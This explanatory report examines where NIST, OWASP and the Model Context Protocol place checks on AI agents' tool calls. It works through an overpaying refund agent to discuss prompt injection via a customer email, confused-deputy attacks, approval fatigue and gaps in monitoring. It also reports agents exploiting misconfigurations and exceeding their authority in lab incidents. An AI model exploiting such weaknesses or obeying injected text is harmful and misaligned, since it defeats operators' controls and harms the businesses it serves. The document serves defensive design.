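# Where AI security frameworks expect tool calls by AI agents to be checked

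## What happens when an AI agent calls a tool, and where can the call be stopped?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and a program called the agent runtime (also called a harness or host) carries them out. The model produces only text, so to look something up, send a message or pay someone, it writes a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The runtime turns that text into a working request and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step.

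A tool call can move money or delete a database, so somebody has to decide which calls may go through. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), OWASP (a non-profit foundation known for its lists of software security risks), and several government cyber agencies and industry groups have published guidance on this. Where they put the check matters because the boundary at which a system enforces its rules determines which operations are visible and which effects it can block, according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a review of recent research (Zhou and Zhang, 2026).

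Suppose a customer emails an online shop to complain about a late parcel. The shop's AI support agent reads the email, looks up the order and calls a tool named refund with an order number and an amount of 1,900 dollars. The shop lets the agent refund 200 dollars at most.

### The path of the call

The shop's agent reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for discovering and calling tools. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced it in 2024, and SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes it as the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools. When its maintainers announced the July 2026 version, they reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work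 among a host, its clients and the tool servers. The host, here the agent runtime, creates one client for each tool server, and the server offers tools and executes the calls. The host keeps the full conversation, and each server receives only the context it needs.

Before any refund, the client asks the server for its list of tools. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tool calls, the server returns a name, a description and an input schema for each tool. The input schema is a machine-readable definition of the arguments the tool takes. A tool can also have an output schema and annotations, which are labels about its behaviour. The runtime places all of this metadata in the model's context, next to the shop's instructions and the customer's email. The model uses this metadata to choose a tool, so a manipulated description can mislead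 the agent before it calls anything.

The model then writes its call, and the runtime parses the text and builds a message from it. Without the identifiers and version details that MCP also requires, the message looks like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "refund",
    "arguments": { "order": "A-1047", "amount": 1900 }
  }
}
```

These lines don't include a limit, a customer or a reason for the refund. An input schema that only requires a whole number accepts both 19 and 1,900. If the tool's author set a maximum of 200 in the schema, any program that validates the arguments against it would catch the error.

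Next the client attaches a credential. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), which builds on the OAuth standard, this is an access token from a separate authorization server, which asks the user for consent where necessary. The client requests the token for one tool server, and the token carries scopes, which are short labels for what its holder may do. A request without a valid token gets an HTTP 401 response. If the token is valid but lacks the scope for refunds, the server should return a 403, and a client acting for a user should then request wider permission from the authorization server. This mechanism is optional in MCP. The specification requires every server to "implement proper access controls", but leaves developers to work out which controls are needed.

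If the shop runs a gateway, a separate service that all traffic between agents and tools passes through, the call now reaches it. Since the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), calls over HTTP must repeat the method and the tool's name in the headers, so that a gateway can act on them without reading the message body. A gateway that reads only those headers can identify a call to the refund tool, but it cannot see the amount unless the tool's author has marked that argument to be copied into a header too. MCP allows this for text, whole numbers and true-or-false values, but not for the schema's general number type, which is the obvious choice for an amount in dollars and cents.

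MCP places its strictest requirements on the tool server. The server must validate all inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize its outputs. The Model Context Protocol (2026) security requirements add that the server must confirm that the token is meant for it and must not pass the token on to another service. The server therefore needs its own credential for the payment system, which is the downstream system in this case, where the tool finally acts and the 1,900 dollars leave the shop's account.

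The server reports success, and the runtime adds the report to the model's context, where it can affect what the agent does next. The runtime adds a refusal to the context in the same way. MCP advises clients to show the model errors, such as a value out of range, so that the model can correct the arguments and try again.

### Prompt injection

The model may have requested 1,900 dollars because it misread 190.0. Or the email may have included a notice to the support system that the limit for this order is now 2,000 dollars. That would be prompt injection, in which the model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. An attacker can type the text into the agent's own input, which is direct injection, or plant it in material the agent reads while working, such as a web page, a log file or, here, a customer's email, which is indirect injection.

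*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a design for securing agents that manage computer clusters, attributes the weakness to agents' inability to reliably distinguish instructions from data. The design assumes that once an injection succeeds, the attacker controls every later choice of tool and argument, and it requires each safeguard to hold anyway. Podala Narasimha supports this with worked attack scenarios but does not measure how often attacks succeed. The assumption is still useful for the refund, because a limit that holds against a hijacked agent also holds against one that misplaces a decimal point.

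### Nine places to stop it

An enforcement position is a point on the path of a tool call where something can refuse or change the call. The refund call has nine, counting the decision to install the tool and the limits on the machine where the agent runs.

| Position | What it can see | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | The tool's metadata, publisher and version, before any call | The refund tool as a whole, for this agent |
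| Model | The email, the order, the shop's instructions and the tool descriptions | To write the call |
| Agent runtime | The conversation and the parsed call with its arguments | To send the call |
| Gateway | The tool's name, the caller's credential and, if it opens the message, the arguments | To forward the call |
| Credential issuer | Who wants access, to which server and with which scopes | A token, or the scope for refunds |
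| Tool server | The arguments, the token and its own records | To execute the call |
| Downstream system | The payment order, the account behind it and the payment history | To move the money |
| Execution environment (sandbox and network limits) | Processes, files and network connections | A connection or a file access |
| Human approver | Whatever the runtime displays | To confirm the refund |

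Each of these positions has only part of the information needed to judge the refund. The model and the runtime have the email, so they can compare the amount with what the customer asked for. MCP is designed to keep the conversation from tool servers, so the server can check the call using only its arguments, its token and any records the server holds. The payment system may have a record that someone already refunded order A-1047 last week, which the email would not show.

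Unlike the other positions, admission comes before there is a call to check. If the shop never gives the agent a refund tool, there is no 1,900-dollar refund call to stop. If it does, the agent can invoke the tool. Zhou and Zhang distinguish this ability from authorization, which governs what the agent is allowed to do with the tool.

The credential issuer can look like a stronger check than it is, because the credential may allow more than the user did. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one particular summary to one recipient, Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential that grants a general permission to send mail. The mail service accepts the credential and would deliver to anyone. The shop's 200-dollar limit on refunds can be lost in the same way. If the token's scope covers refunds of any amount, a call to refund 1,900 dollars carries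 a valid token. To keep the limit, someone has to build it into the checks that the tool server or the payment system makes, or enforce it before the request gets there.

The execution environment has no information about refunds, but it can control which other checks the agent can avoid. In Podala Narasimha's design, network rules let the agent reach only a single model provider, the gateway and the service that looks up internet addresses. The agent has no direct route to the system that controls the cluster, so it has to make any changes through the gateway. A second rule, inside that control system, forbids agents to delete workloads or scale them down to zero, even if they get round the gateway with a stolen token. The shop's equivalent of this second rule would be a 200-dollar cap in the payment system itself, on the account that the refund tool uses.

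### Deciding and enforcing

To stop the refund, the system has to determine that 1,900 is over the limit and block the call. Access-control engineers assign these two jobs to separate components. NIST defines a policy decision point (PDP) as the component that computes access decisions by evaluating the applicable policies, and a policy enforcement point (PEP) as the component that enforces those decisions when it receives a request for a protected resource. Both can run in one program or on different machines.

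Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is an example of this split. The operator sets up a gateway and a policy engine. In the AWS tutorial, the policy engine acts as the PDP by evaluating each call against stored rules, and the gateway holds the call until the engine decides. Once the operator attaches a policy to the gateway, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits. AWS describes this as a checkpoint that the model cannot circumvent, but the guarantee covers only the traffic that the operator routes through the gateway.

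Some of the nine positions only decide what is allowed and rely on another component to enforce it. A human approver decides whether a call may proceed, but the runtime has to hold the call until the approver answers. An authorization server decides what a token allows, perhaps long before the refund, and the tool server that later reads the token enforces that decision. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, describes the authorization server's role as, roughly, establishing who someone is and what they have been granted, while the tool server still checks the token, the token's scopes and its own local policy.

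A tool call should be checked wherever it comes from. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* focuses protection on individual resources, such as services and accounts, and no longer treats a position inside the company network as the main sign of safety. Under that approach, the refund needs a check even if the agent, the gateway and the payment system are all in the same data centre.

### Rules and judgements

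A decision point can apply a fixed rule or use a model to evaluate the call. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a rule very close to the shop's: only a user named John may process refunds, and only up to 500 dollars. In Cedar, a policy language that AWS developed, the condition on the amount is `context.input.amount < 500`. The rule is deterministic, so the same call always gets the same answer, whatever the email contained. But a deterministic rule can still be worded incorrectly. AWS states the requirement as "$500 or less", while the condition would refuse a refund of exactly 500 dollars.

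The alternative is to show a model the email, the order and the proposed refund and ask whether the payment looks justified. A model can consider circumstances that nobody thought to write into a rule, for instance that the customer complained about a late parcel and never asked for money. But its answer may vary between runs, and if the email contains an injection, the judging model reads that too. Podala Narasimha therefore treats system prompts, input classifiers and a model's safety training as measures that make misbehaviour less likely but guarantee nothing. There is little reason to accept these risks when enforcing a numerical limit such as 200 dollars, but a fixed rule may be unable to test whether a refund of 150 dollars is deserved.

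Checks commonly combine deterministic rules with the interpretation of ordinary language. AWS lets administrators describe a policy in ordinary language instead of writing Cedar by hand. The resulting rule runs deterministically, but someone still has to verify that it matches what the administrator meant. Zhou and Zhang make the same point about research systems that generate checking code or extract rules from policy documents, where correctness depends on whether the translation preserves the intended restriction.

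### The force of the documents

The documents that recommend or require these checks are not equally binding. A control catalogue, such as NIST's Special Publication 800-53, lists safeguards, and an organisation selects those that fit its systems. The catalogue becomes compulsory when a law, a contract or the organisation's own policy requires it. A risk list, such as OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, describes dangers and suggests remedies, but following it is voluntary. A law binds everyone within its scope, and a regulator or a court can enforce it.

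A technical specification such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) binds those who want their software to conform to it. It uses MUST for a requirement, SHOULD for a strong recommendation and MAY for an option. For the refund, MCP requires the tool server to validate the amount but only recommends that a human be able to deny tool calls, so a shop that never asks a person can still conform. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, the version before the current one, states that MCP itself cannot enforce its security principles and leaves it to implementors to build consent and access controls into their applications.

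Drafts and consultations carry even less weight. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper that was open for comment until April 2026, consists mostly of questions. One is how to establish least privilege, which limits an agent to the access its task needs, when nobody can fully predict the agent's actions. Another is which controls limit the damage after a prompt injection has succeeded. The paper proposes a project to demonstrate answers with commercial products, and its disclaimer leaves the risk assessment to whoever adopts the measures.

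## Where does NIST expect the check on a tool call to be made?

NIST has not yet published a set of security controls written for AI agents. To work out where it would stop the 1,900-dollar refund, a reader has to combine general access-control texts with a draft concept paper, two blog posts and a list of voluntary practices for AI laboratories. Together, these documents place the decision outside the model. They cover the agent's credential in the most detail, and give much less guidance on which component should read a call's arguments and check the 1,900 dollars against the 200-dollar limit.

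### The general access controls

Four controls in NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, apply directly to a tool call. AC-3, access enforcement, requires a system to enforce the authorizations the organisation approved. If the shop has approved refunds of up to 200 dollars, some component has to block a refund of 1,900 dollars. AC-3 lets the shop choose the component, so it could use a rule in the gateway or a cap in the payment system. An instruction in the model's prompt not to exceed 200 dollars would be a weak way to meet the control, because a prompt injection can lead the model to ignore it.

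AC-6, least privilege, applies to users and to processes that act for them, and an agent can fairly be described as such a process. Under AC-6, an agent that only answers questions about deliveries should have no refund tool, and one that handles refunds should not hold a credential for the whole payment system. Applying the control requires knowing in advance what access the task needs, which is the difficulty Booth and colleagues raised about agents.

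AC-4, information flow enforcement, concerns where data may be sent. The shop's agent may need both to read customers' addresses and to send email, but it could still do harm by emailing an address to an attacker. To apply AC-4, the shop has to write a rule that covers the two actions together. Enforcing that rule requires identifying which text in an outgoing email came from the customer database, which is difficult once a language model has rewritten it.

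SC-7, boundary protection, calls for monitoring and controlling communications at a system's outer boundary and at important points inside it. Of the four, it comes closest to specifying where the check should be made, since it points to a gateway or to network rules around the machine where the agent runs. But the agent is supposed to reach the payment service, so a boundary device that checks only destinations would let the 1,900 dollars through.

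SP 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture*, puts the policy enforcement point (PEP) between the requester and the requested resource. The PEP can be a single component or be split into two parts, one on the requesting machine and another in front of the resource. In an agent system, the runtime could hold the first part, and a gateway or the tool server could hold the second. The model fits neither role because it produces the request.

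The refund involves two requests of this kind, one from the agent to the tool server and one from the tool server to the payment system. Zero-trust principles call for a check on both. But the only credential in the second request is the tool server's. Unless the server supplies the information in some other way, the payment system can't determine which agent requested the refund or on whose behalf.

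Zero-trust decisions depend heavily on who is asking, from which device and for which resource. An agent that has followed an instruction in a customer's email can still pass these checks, because it is the right agent on the right machine, asking for a tool it is allowed to use. The shop also has to write a policy condition on the amount.

NIST's general texts on AI don't specify where a tool call should be checked either. In slides for a January 2026 workshop on its draft Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), NIST (2026) listed several strands of work, including the AI Risk Management Framework and AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems and ways to mitigate them. The Risk Management Framework is organised by four functions that an organisation carries out (govern, map, measure and manage), AI 100-2 by type of attack, and the Cyber AI Profile by the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity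 Framework. None is organised by the steps a request passes through, so a team that uses them to identify indirect prompt injection as a risk still has to work out which component should refuse the resulting call.

### An overlay for agents

NIST could do that work for them in an overlay, a document that selects controls from SP 800-53 and adapts them to one kind of system. An overlay for agents would be the natural place to specify, for example, which component enforces AC-3 on a tool call. NIST has been planning one since the summer of 2025, when it published a concept paper for a series of AI overlays.

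NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists five proposed use cases. Two are for agents, one covering single agents and the other systems of several agents. The others cover generative AI assistants, predictive AI and AI developers. When NIST updated the page on 20 October 2026, the only draft available for download was an annotated outline for predictive AI from January. Predictive systems, such as those that score loan applications, do not normally call tools, so the outline is unlikely to help much with the refund. The page gives no date for the agent overlays.

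It does give training and test data, model weights and configuration settings as examples of the components that the overlays will protect, but it doesn't include tools or their descriptions. The agent overlays may well add tools, but for now the examples are better suited to a system that produces answers than to one that acts.

The October update also changed the project's name from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to the present title. An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US executive departments and agencies to use "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". NIST has not altered its earlier documents, so the same programme now appears under both terms. "SI agent" in the newer documents means the same as "AI agent" in the older ones.

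### The agent identity project

NIST's work on agents has moved faster at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. The NCCoE's project began with a concept paper that Booth and colleagues published in February 2026. They proposed focusing on agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation has more control over both the agent and the systems it uses, and leaving agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

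Most of the standards Booth and colleagues considered deal with identity. OAuth and OpenID Connect cover tokens and sign-in, SPIFFE gives a running program a cryptographic identity, and SCIM creates and removes accounts across systems. Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) is more closely related to deciding whether to allow a single call. It represents users, objects, their attributes and the policies that apply to them as one graph, which software can use to determine whether a particular access is allowed. It can also update policies in response to events.

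One idea in the concept paper could bear directly on prompt injection. Booth and colleagues want to track where prompts and other input data came from, so that decisions about an agent's actions can take the origin into account. In the shop's case, the policy decision point (PDP) would have information showing that the refund request followed a customer's email and that no member of staff had asked for it. It could then refuse the call or require approval. The paper does not describe a mechanism, and it faces the same difficulty as AC-4, because somebody has to keep track of the origin while the model reads, summarises and rewrites the data.

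Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said the agency received around 650 emails in response, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. He also said that standards are normally much more mature by the time the NCCoE begins this kind of work. Respondents disagreed over whether to extend or replace the existing identity standards, and the larger group favoured extending them.

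### Putting the limit in the credential

The first substantial guidance from those comments was NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post of 27 August 2026 by Bill Fisher and Galluzzo. It describes organisations repeating old mistakes with new software. People share their own passwords with agents, which makes it hard to tell afterwards who did what. Developers give agents long-lived API keys that work for anyone who holds them, and leave the keys in configuration files and logs. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identity, tied to the user or system that operates it, and credentials that are short-lived, narrow in scope and valid for only one recipient. They write that "model-only" guardrails are not yet fully equipped to deal with the security problems that agents bring.

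Narrow scope matters most for the refund, since an ordinary scope for refunds covers any amount. Fisher and Galluzzo point to Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), an OAuth extension that lets a client ask for something more exact. The shop could define a request like this one, in which every field after the type is its own invention:

```json
{
  "type": "refund",
  "order": "A-1047",
  "max_amount": 200
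}
```

If the authorization server grants the request, it issues a token valid for one order and at most 200 dollars. The tool server compares that limit with the amount in the call and refuses to pay 1,900 dollars. The credential then allows only what the shop allowed, but this requires the authorization server to put the limit in the token and the tool server to enforce it. A tool server that checks only whether the token is genuine would still pay the 1,900 dollars.

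NIST also recommends measures against token theft, such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which ties a token to a cryptographic key so that someone who copies the token from a log can't use it without the key. DPoP doesn't protect against an attacker who steers the agent with injected text, because the agent has the key and will use it.

Another specification, Transaction Tokens, could help the payment system identify who made the original request. Its developers are looking at ways to carry the authorization context along a chain of calls, so that each delegation can reduce the authority it passes on. The payment system could then determine that the tool server was acting for the support agent on a single order. Fisher and Galluzzo describe this as work in progress.

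For the decision itself, they mention AuthZEN, a standard interface to external decision and enforcement points. A component that holds a request can use it to check with a policy decision point (PDP) whether a given subject may perform a given action on a given resource. The gateway, the tool server and the payment system could all use the same rule on refunds, and the shop could change the limit in one place. AuthZEN standardises the request to the PDP and the response, but the organisation decides which of these components should send that request and hold the call until the response arrives.

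NIST acknowledges that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may gain more access by exploiting a vulnerability or finding a forgotten credential. For example, an agent with a narrow token for the refund tool could still gain more access if it can read a file that contains an old administrator's key. Fisher and Galluzzo conclude that an organisation has to manage credentials properly across the whole enterprise, which is a much larger job than configuring one agent.

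### The runtime and the sandbox

For agents on a user's own computer, Fisher and Galluzzo discuss controls on the environment the agent runs in. Developers often run these agents under their own accounts, so the agent can do whatever the developer can, and its actions look like the developer's. NIST wants local agents to run in a hardened harness, its word for the agent runtime, so that users and organisations can constrain them from the start. It also suggests a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, where the agent can run code and terminal commands with access to less of the machine.

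This makes the runtime a recognized place for control, but the post doesn't specify what a hardened harness should check before it sends a call, or whether it should consult an external PDP. A working sandbox can keep an agent away from the developer's files, but it doesn't stop an agent with permission to call the payment tool from refunding a customer too much.

### Approval fatigue

Many organisations regard human approval as a fundamental control on agents, but NIST warns against relying on it too heavily. Fisher and Galluzzo compare repeated approval requests to "MFA bombing", in which an attacker with a stolen password sends the owner login prompts until the owner approves one to make them stop. A user whose agent keeps asking for permission can similarly get into the habit of clicking "allow" to keep the work moving, and the record then shows human approval for a request the user didn't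 assess.

The comparison is plausible, though Fisher and Galluzzo offer no measurements of how quickly people stop reading an agent's requests. In MFA bombing, every prompt comes from an attacker, so the user can safely refuse them all. Most requests from a working agent are legitimate, which probably makes a bad one harder to spot. If the shop's staff approve eighty small refunds in a morning, they may approve one for 1,900 dollars without noticing the difference. A fixed limit that blocks such a refund, or sends only refunds above 200 dollars to a person, would leave staff with fewer requests to decide on and more reason to read each one.

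A request for human input can also be a risk. MCP's elicitation feature lets software ask the user for more information during a task. NIST points out that software could use it to ask for a password, which would let the agent impersonate the user. MCP's documentation warns against using elicitation for sensitive information. Model providers are developing approved "flight plans" for an agent's actions, which could reduce the number of interruptions. Some component would still have to compare each call with the plan and stop any that depart from it.

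### The ten design tenets

On 27 October 2026 NIST followed the August post with ten principles, set out in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Booth (2026) wrote it with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE. This summary relies on Biometric Update's press account, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The tenets treat each agent as an accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. They call for human involvement when the stakes rise and for a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot alter. NIST's view of safeguards in the model is firmer than in August: "guardrails alone are insufficient."

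Two of the tenets affect where the check belongs. One separates policy from the agent, so that the agent's decisions don't affect what it is permitted to do. For the shop, this means the 200-dollar limit can't be set only in the model's prompt. It is less clear whether the limit could be set in the runtime. If "agent" means the model and the runtime together, the policy has to be in a gateway or further along the path. If it means only the part that chooses actions, a rule in the runtime could qualify, provided that the agent can't change the rule. A coding agent with write access to its own configuration files might not meet that condition.

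The other calls for deterministic access decisions. A Cedar rule like the one that caps John's refunds would meet this requirement. A language model couldn't make the final decision on a refund, though it could still send a suspicious one to a member of staff.

Biometric Update describes how the tenets of delegation, least privilege, policy separation and deterministic decisions combine to defend against a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has it. The customer who writes a false limit into an email is attempting this. Delegation would establish for whom the agent is acting, and least privilege would confine its token to one order. Policy separation would prevent the email from changing the real limit, and a deterministic rule would then block the 1,900-dollar refund however persuasive the email was. If the shop had only delegation and least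 privilege, an agent working on the right order with a properly issued token could still refund too much.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It plans to test the tenets in demonstrations for both enterprises and consumers, a wider scope than the concept paper's. According to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, the NCCoE outlined one such demonstration in September, on identifying and authorizing agents in software development and operations. The final product will be a practice guide with example architectures and build details. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* says the project will publish resources and take comments on a rolling basis until then. The tenets therefore indicate NIST's direction, but an organisation can't yet claim conformity with a finished NIST design.

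### The October practices for AI laboratories

NIST's most concrete advice on gateways and sandboxes comes from a different project. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and evaluating highly capable agents. The practices are intended mainly for AI laboratories but may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

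The first practice covers technical controls. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should limit an agent's access to the information, systems and tools its tasks need, and use infrastructure only once where possible. Network access should follow a strict allowlist, which blocks every destination not listed, and the connections an agent needs should pass through a monitored gateway. The agencies ask operators to assume, when building these controls, that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities" (quoted in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*).

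An allowlist would stop an agent under evaluation from reaching an outside company's servers, the kind of incident the agencies have in mind. It would not stop the refund, because the payment service would be on the shop's allowlist. The published accounts do not mention inspecting tool arguments.

The practices call for more testing of safeguards than the identity project does. According to The Vanguard USA, operators should attack their own controls before deployment and place decoys that reveal when an agent has got past its limits. Before restarting an agent after an incident, they should confirm that the monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work. The shop could test its own safeguards by sending a test refund of 201 dollars after every change to its gateway.

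The agencies define control incidents narrowly, as those in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies or safeguards. According to the National Law Review, an action counts as instructed if an adversary caused it, so the results of a prompt injection fall outside the definition. If the shop's agent overpays because of text hidden in the email, that is an ordinary cybersecurity matter. If it exceeds its limit without an adversary's prompting, the overpayment could be a control incident, and the agencies include unauthorized financial transactions among their examples. The distinction helps investigators but is of little use to the component that has to refuse the payment, because the request is for 1,900 dollars in both cases.

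### The objection about identity

The agencies name four layers for monitoring: the model, the harness, the host (the machine on which the agent runs) and the network. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that this leaves out identity, meaning the OAuth grants, service accounts and API tokens through which a deployed agent acts. By the co-founder's count, four laboratories disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorized agent behaviour between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. An affected organisation has no access to the laboratory's model or harness, but it does have its own record, not written by the agent, of which identity logged in and what that identity did.

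The argument is strong for the victims of an incident. It also applies to the shop, because a vendor may own the support agent's runtime, while the shop or its payment provider owns the payment system's log. The author works for a security vendor and makes the argument in an opinion article, but the argument does not depend on how large the count is.

The objection is too strong as a description of the whole document, though. The practices include least-privilege access, and TechRadar itself cites one that directs laboratories to revoke credentials they control. The agencies also refer to NIST's report on protecting identity tokens, IR 8587, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices therefore cover restricting and revoking identity, but don't list it among the places to monitor. Monitoring is also separate from enforcement. A fifth monitoring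 layer would help the shop discover the overpayment, but stopping it would still require a component that holds the call until a decision is made on whether to allow it.

Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop, attended by more than 400 people, also saw limits in identity monitoring. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the workshop report says that conventional monitoring of networks, machines and identities may miss prompt injection and unauthorized agent actions, and that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to many connected services. The report also says that revoking credentials and containing an agent by the scope of its authorization need more attention. NIST plans to issue guidance for incidents involving autonomous agents and to update SP 800-61, its main text on incident response, according to MeriTalk's *NIST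 Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Which positions NIST names

NIST's texts on agents touch all nine positions on the path of the refund, but very unevenly.

| Position | NIST's treatment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Implied | The October practices limit an agent to the tools its task needs |
| Model | Named as insufficient alone | The August post and the tenets |
| Agent runtime | Named, without specific checks | The hardened harness in the August post; a monitoring layer in October |
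| Gateway | Named for network traffic | The allowlist and monitored gateway in the October practices |
| Credential issuer | Named, in most detail | Short-lived, narrow tokens in the August post |
| Tool server | Implied | A token valid for one recipient needs a recipient that checks it |
| Downstream system | Implied | Zero trust protects each resource |
| Execution environment | Named | Sandboxes and single-use infrastructure |
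| Human approver | Named, with a warning | Approval fatigue in the August post |

The clearest omission is a check on the call's arguments. Neither the August post nor the published accounts of the tenets and the October practices assign a particular component to compare 1,900 with 200. A shop that adopted Rich Authorization Requests would have the limit in its token, and MCP requires the tool server to validate its inputs, so the two would work well together. But the shop has to connect them itself and make sure that the server reads the limit as well as the signature.

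The other weak point is how tools are admitted. The August post has no step at which anyone reviews a tool's description before the model reads it, and limiting the number of tools an agent has is no substitute for examining each one. SP 800-53 has integrity and supply-chain controls that an organisation could extend to tools. The agent overlays would be the obvious place for NIST to require a review of tool descriptions and a check on arguments, but neither overlay has reached a public draft.

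## Where do OWASP's lists and guides place the check?

OWASP is more definite than NIST about where the check belongs. In its 2025 advice on excessive agency, OWASP tells developers to authorize actions in the downstream system, which for the 1,900-dollar refund is the payment system. Its newer lists add a check just before a call executes, according to security companies that have summarized them. A shop can have both checks, but it has to work out for itself which rules to put in each.

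Two of OWASP's lists apply to the refund. The Top 10 for LLM Applications was first published in 2023, and its current edition dates from August 2026. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications came out on 9 December 2025. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for agents, the LLM list covers a model that is one component of an application, while the agentic list applies once the model can call tools, carry memory between sessions and cause effects in other systems. The shop's support agent pays out money, so it falls under the agentic list, but OWASP's most explicit instruction about where to authorize a call is in the LLM list.

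### The 2025 entry on excessive agency

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as a vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever made the model go wrong. The definition therefore covers both a false limit planted in an email and a misplaced decimal point. OWASP traces the vulnerability to tools with functions the job doesn't need, tool accounts with too many permissions on other systems, or applications that carry out high-impact actions without an independent check.

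OWASP lists eight preventive measures, which this table assigns to the nine positions from the refund example. OWASP doesn't use those positions, so some of the assignments are approximate.

| OWASP's advice | Position | What it means for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Offer the agent only the tools it needs | Admission | An agent that answers delivery questions gets no refund tool |
| Give each tool only the functions it needs | Tool server | The refund tool can't change a customer's bank details |
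| Avoid open-ended tools, such as a shell | Admission | The agent gets a log search tool in place of a command line |
| Limit the tool's permissions on other systems | Downstream system | The account behind the tool can refund customers but can't pay suppliers |
| Act in the user's context, with minimum scope | Credential issuer | The token covers only what this task requires |
| Have a person approve high-impact actions | Human approver | A member of staff confirms large refunds |
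| Authorize in downstream systems and validate every request | Downstream system | The payment system refuses 1,900 dollars |
| Sanitize the model's inputs and outputs | Agent runtime | The runtime rejects a malformed amount |

OWASP is most direct about where the check belongs in its seventh measure, where it tells developers to implement authorization in downstream systems "rather than relying on an LLM" to decide whether an action is allowed. It also calls for complete mediation, which means checking every request that tools make to downstream systems against a security policy. This principle doesn't specify where the check happens, so a gateway in front of the payment system could apply the policy, as long as no request can reach the payment system another way.

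OWASP also recommends that an action taken on a user's behalf run in that user's context. Its example is a tool that reads a user's code repository after the user has signed in through OAuth. This suits a personal assistant, because the repository already has rules about what that user may read. It is harder to apply to the refund, because the customer who wrote the email has no authority to issue refunds and the agent has to act with the shop's authority. The payment system has no permissions set for this customer, so the shop needs to give the support agent its own account with a limit.

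OWASP suggests putting the human approval step in the tool itself or in the downstream system, whereas in the refund example the runtime held the call while a person decided. A tool that posts to social media, for example, would contain the routine that asks the user before posting. Any agent using the tool would then trigger the same approval request, even if its runtime was badly configured. The drawback is that an MCP tool server doesn't have the conversation, so a member of staff asked to approve a refund by the tool would have to look up the email to find out what the customer wanted.

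OWASP lists logging and rate limits separately from the eight measures. It says they won't prevent excessive agency but can reduce the damage, since limiting the number of harmful actions gives people more time to notice them.

### What the 2026 edition changed

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list. Earlier editions relied on a vote among practitioners. For this one, according to Respan, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, classified the 6,639 that had enough detail, and gave them a quarter of the weight in the ranking. The results of the vote and the incident data were consistent for excessive agency.

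This is reasonable evidence that agents with too much access cause real losses, but it is little evidence of which check would have prevented them, because the ranking sorts incidents by type of risk and doesn't compare systems with different safeguards. Incident counts also leave out attacks that defenders stopped. Prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten on the count alone, which the project's leaders attribute to how hard teams work to block it.

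The new advice matters more for the refund than the new rank does. According to Respan's summary, under the 2026 entry, trusted code outside the model holds the credentials and the ability to change anything, and a deterministic policy engine rechecks the intent and arguments of privileged calls at execution time. This check covers the comparison of 1,900 with 200, which NIST's texts don't assign to any component. The engine could run in the runtime, in a gateway or at the tool server, but Respan's summary doesn't specify which.

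To recheck the arguments, the engine only has to compare two numbers, but checking the intent requires a trustworthy record of what somebody wanted, and the model's own explanation is a poor source for it. *2. Input threats*, a chapter of OWASP's AI Exchange, recommends recording an agent's stated plan and reasoning to spot actions that depart from the plan. It also warns that this reasoning is model output and may not reflect the computation inside the model. If an email has led the agent to use a limit of 2,000 dollars, the stated plan may match the call. The shop would do better to take the intent from a source the email can't alter, such as a refund request that staff have entered against the order.

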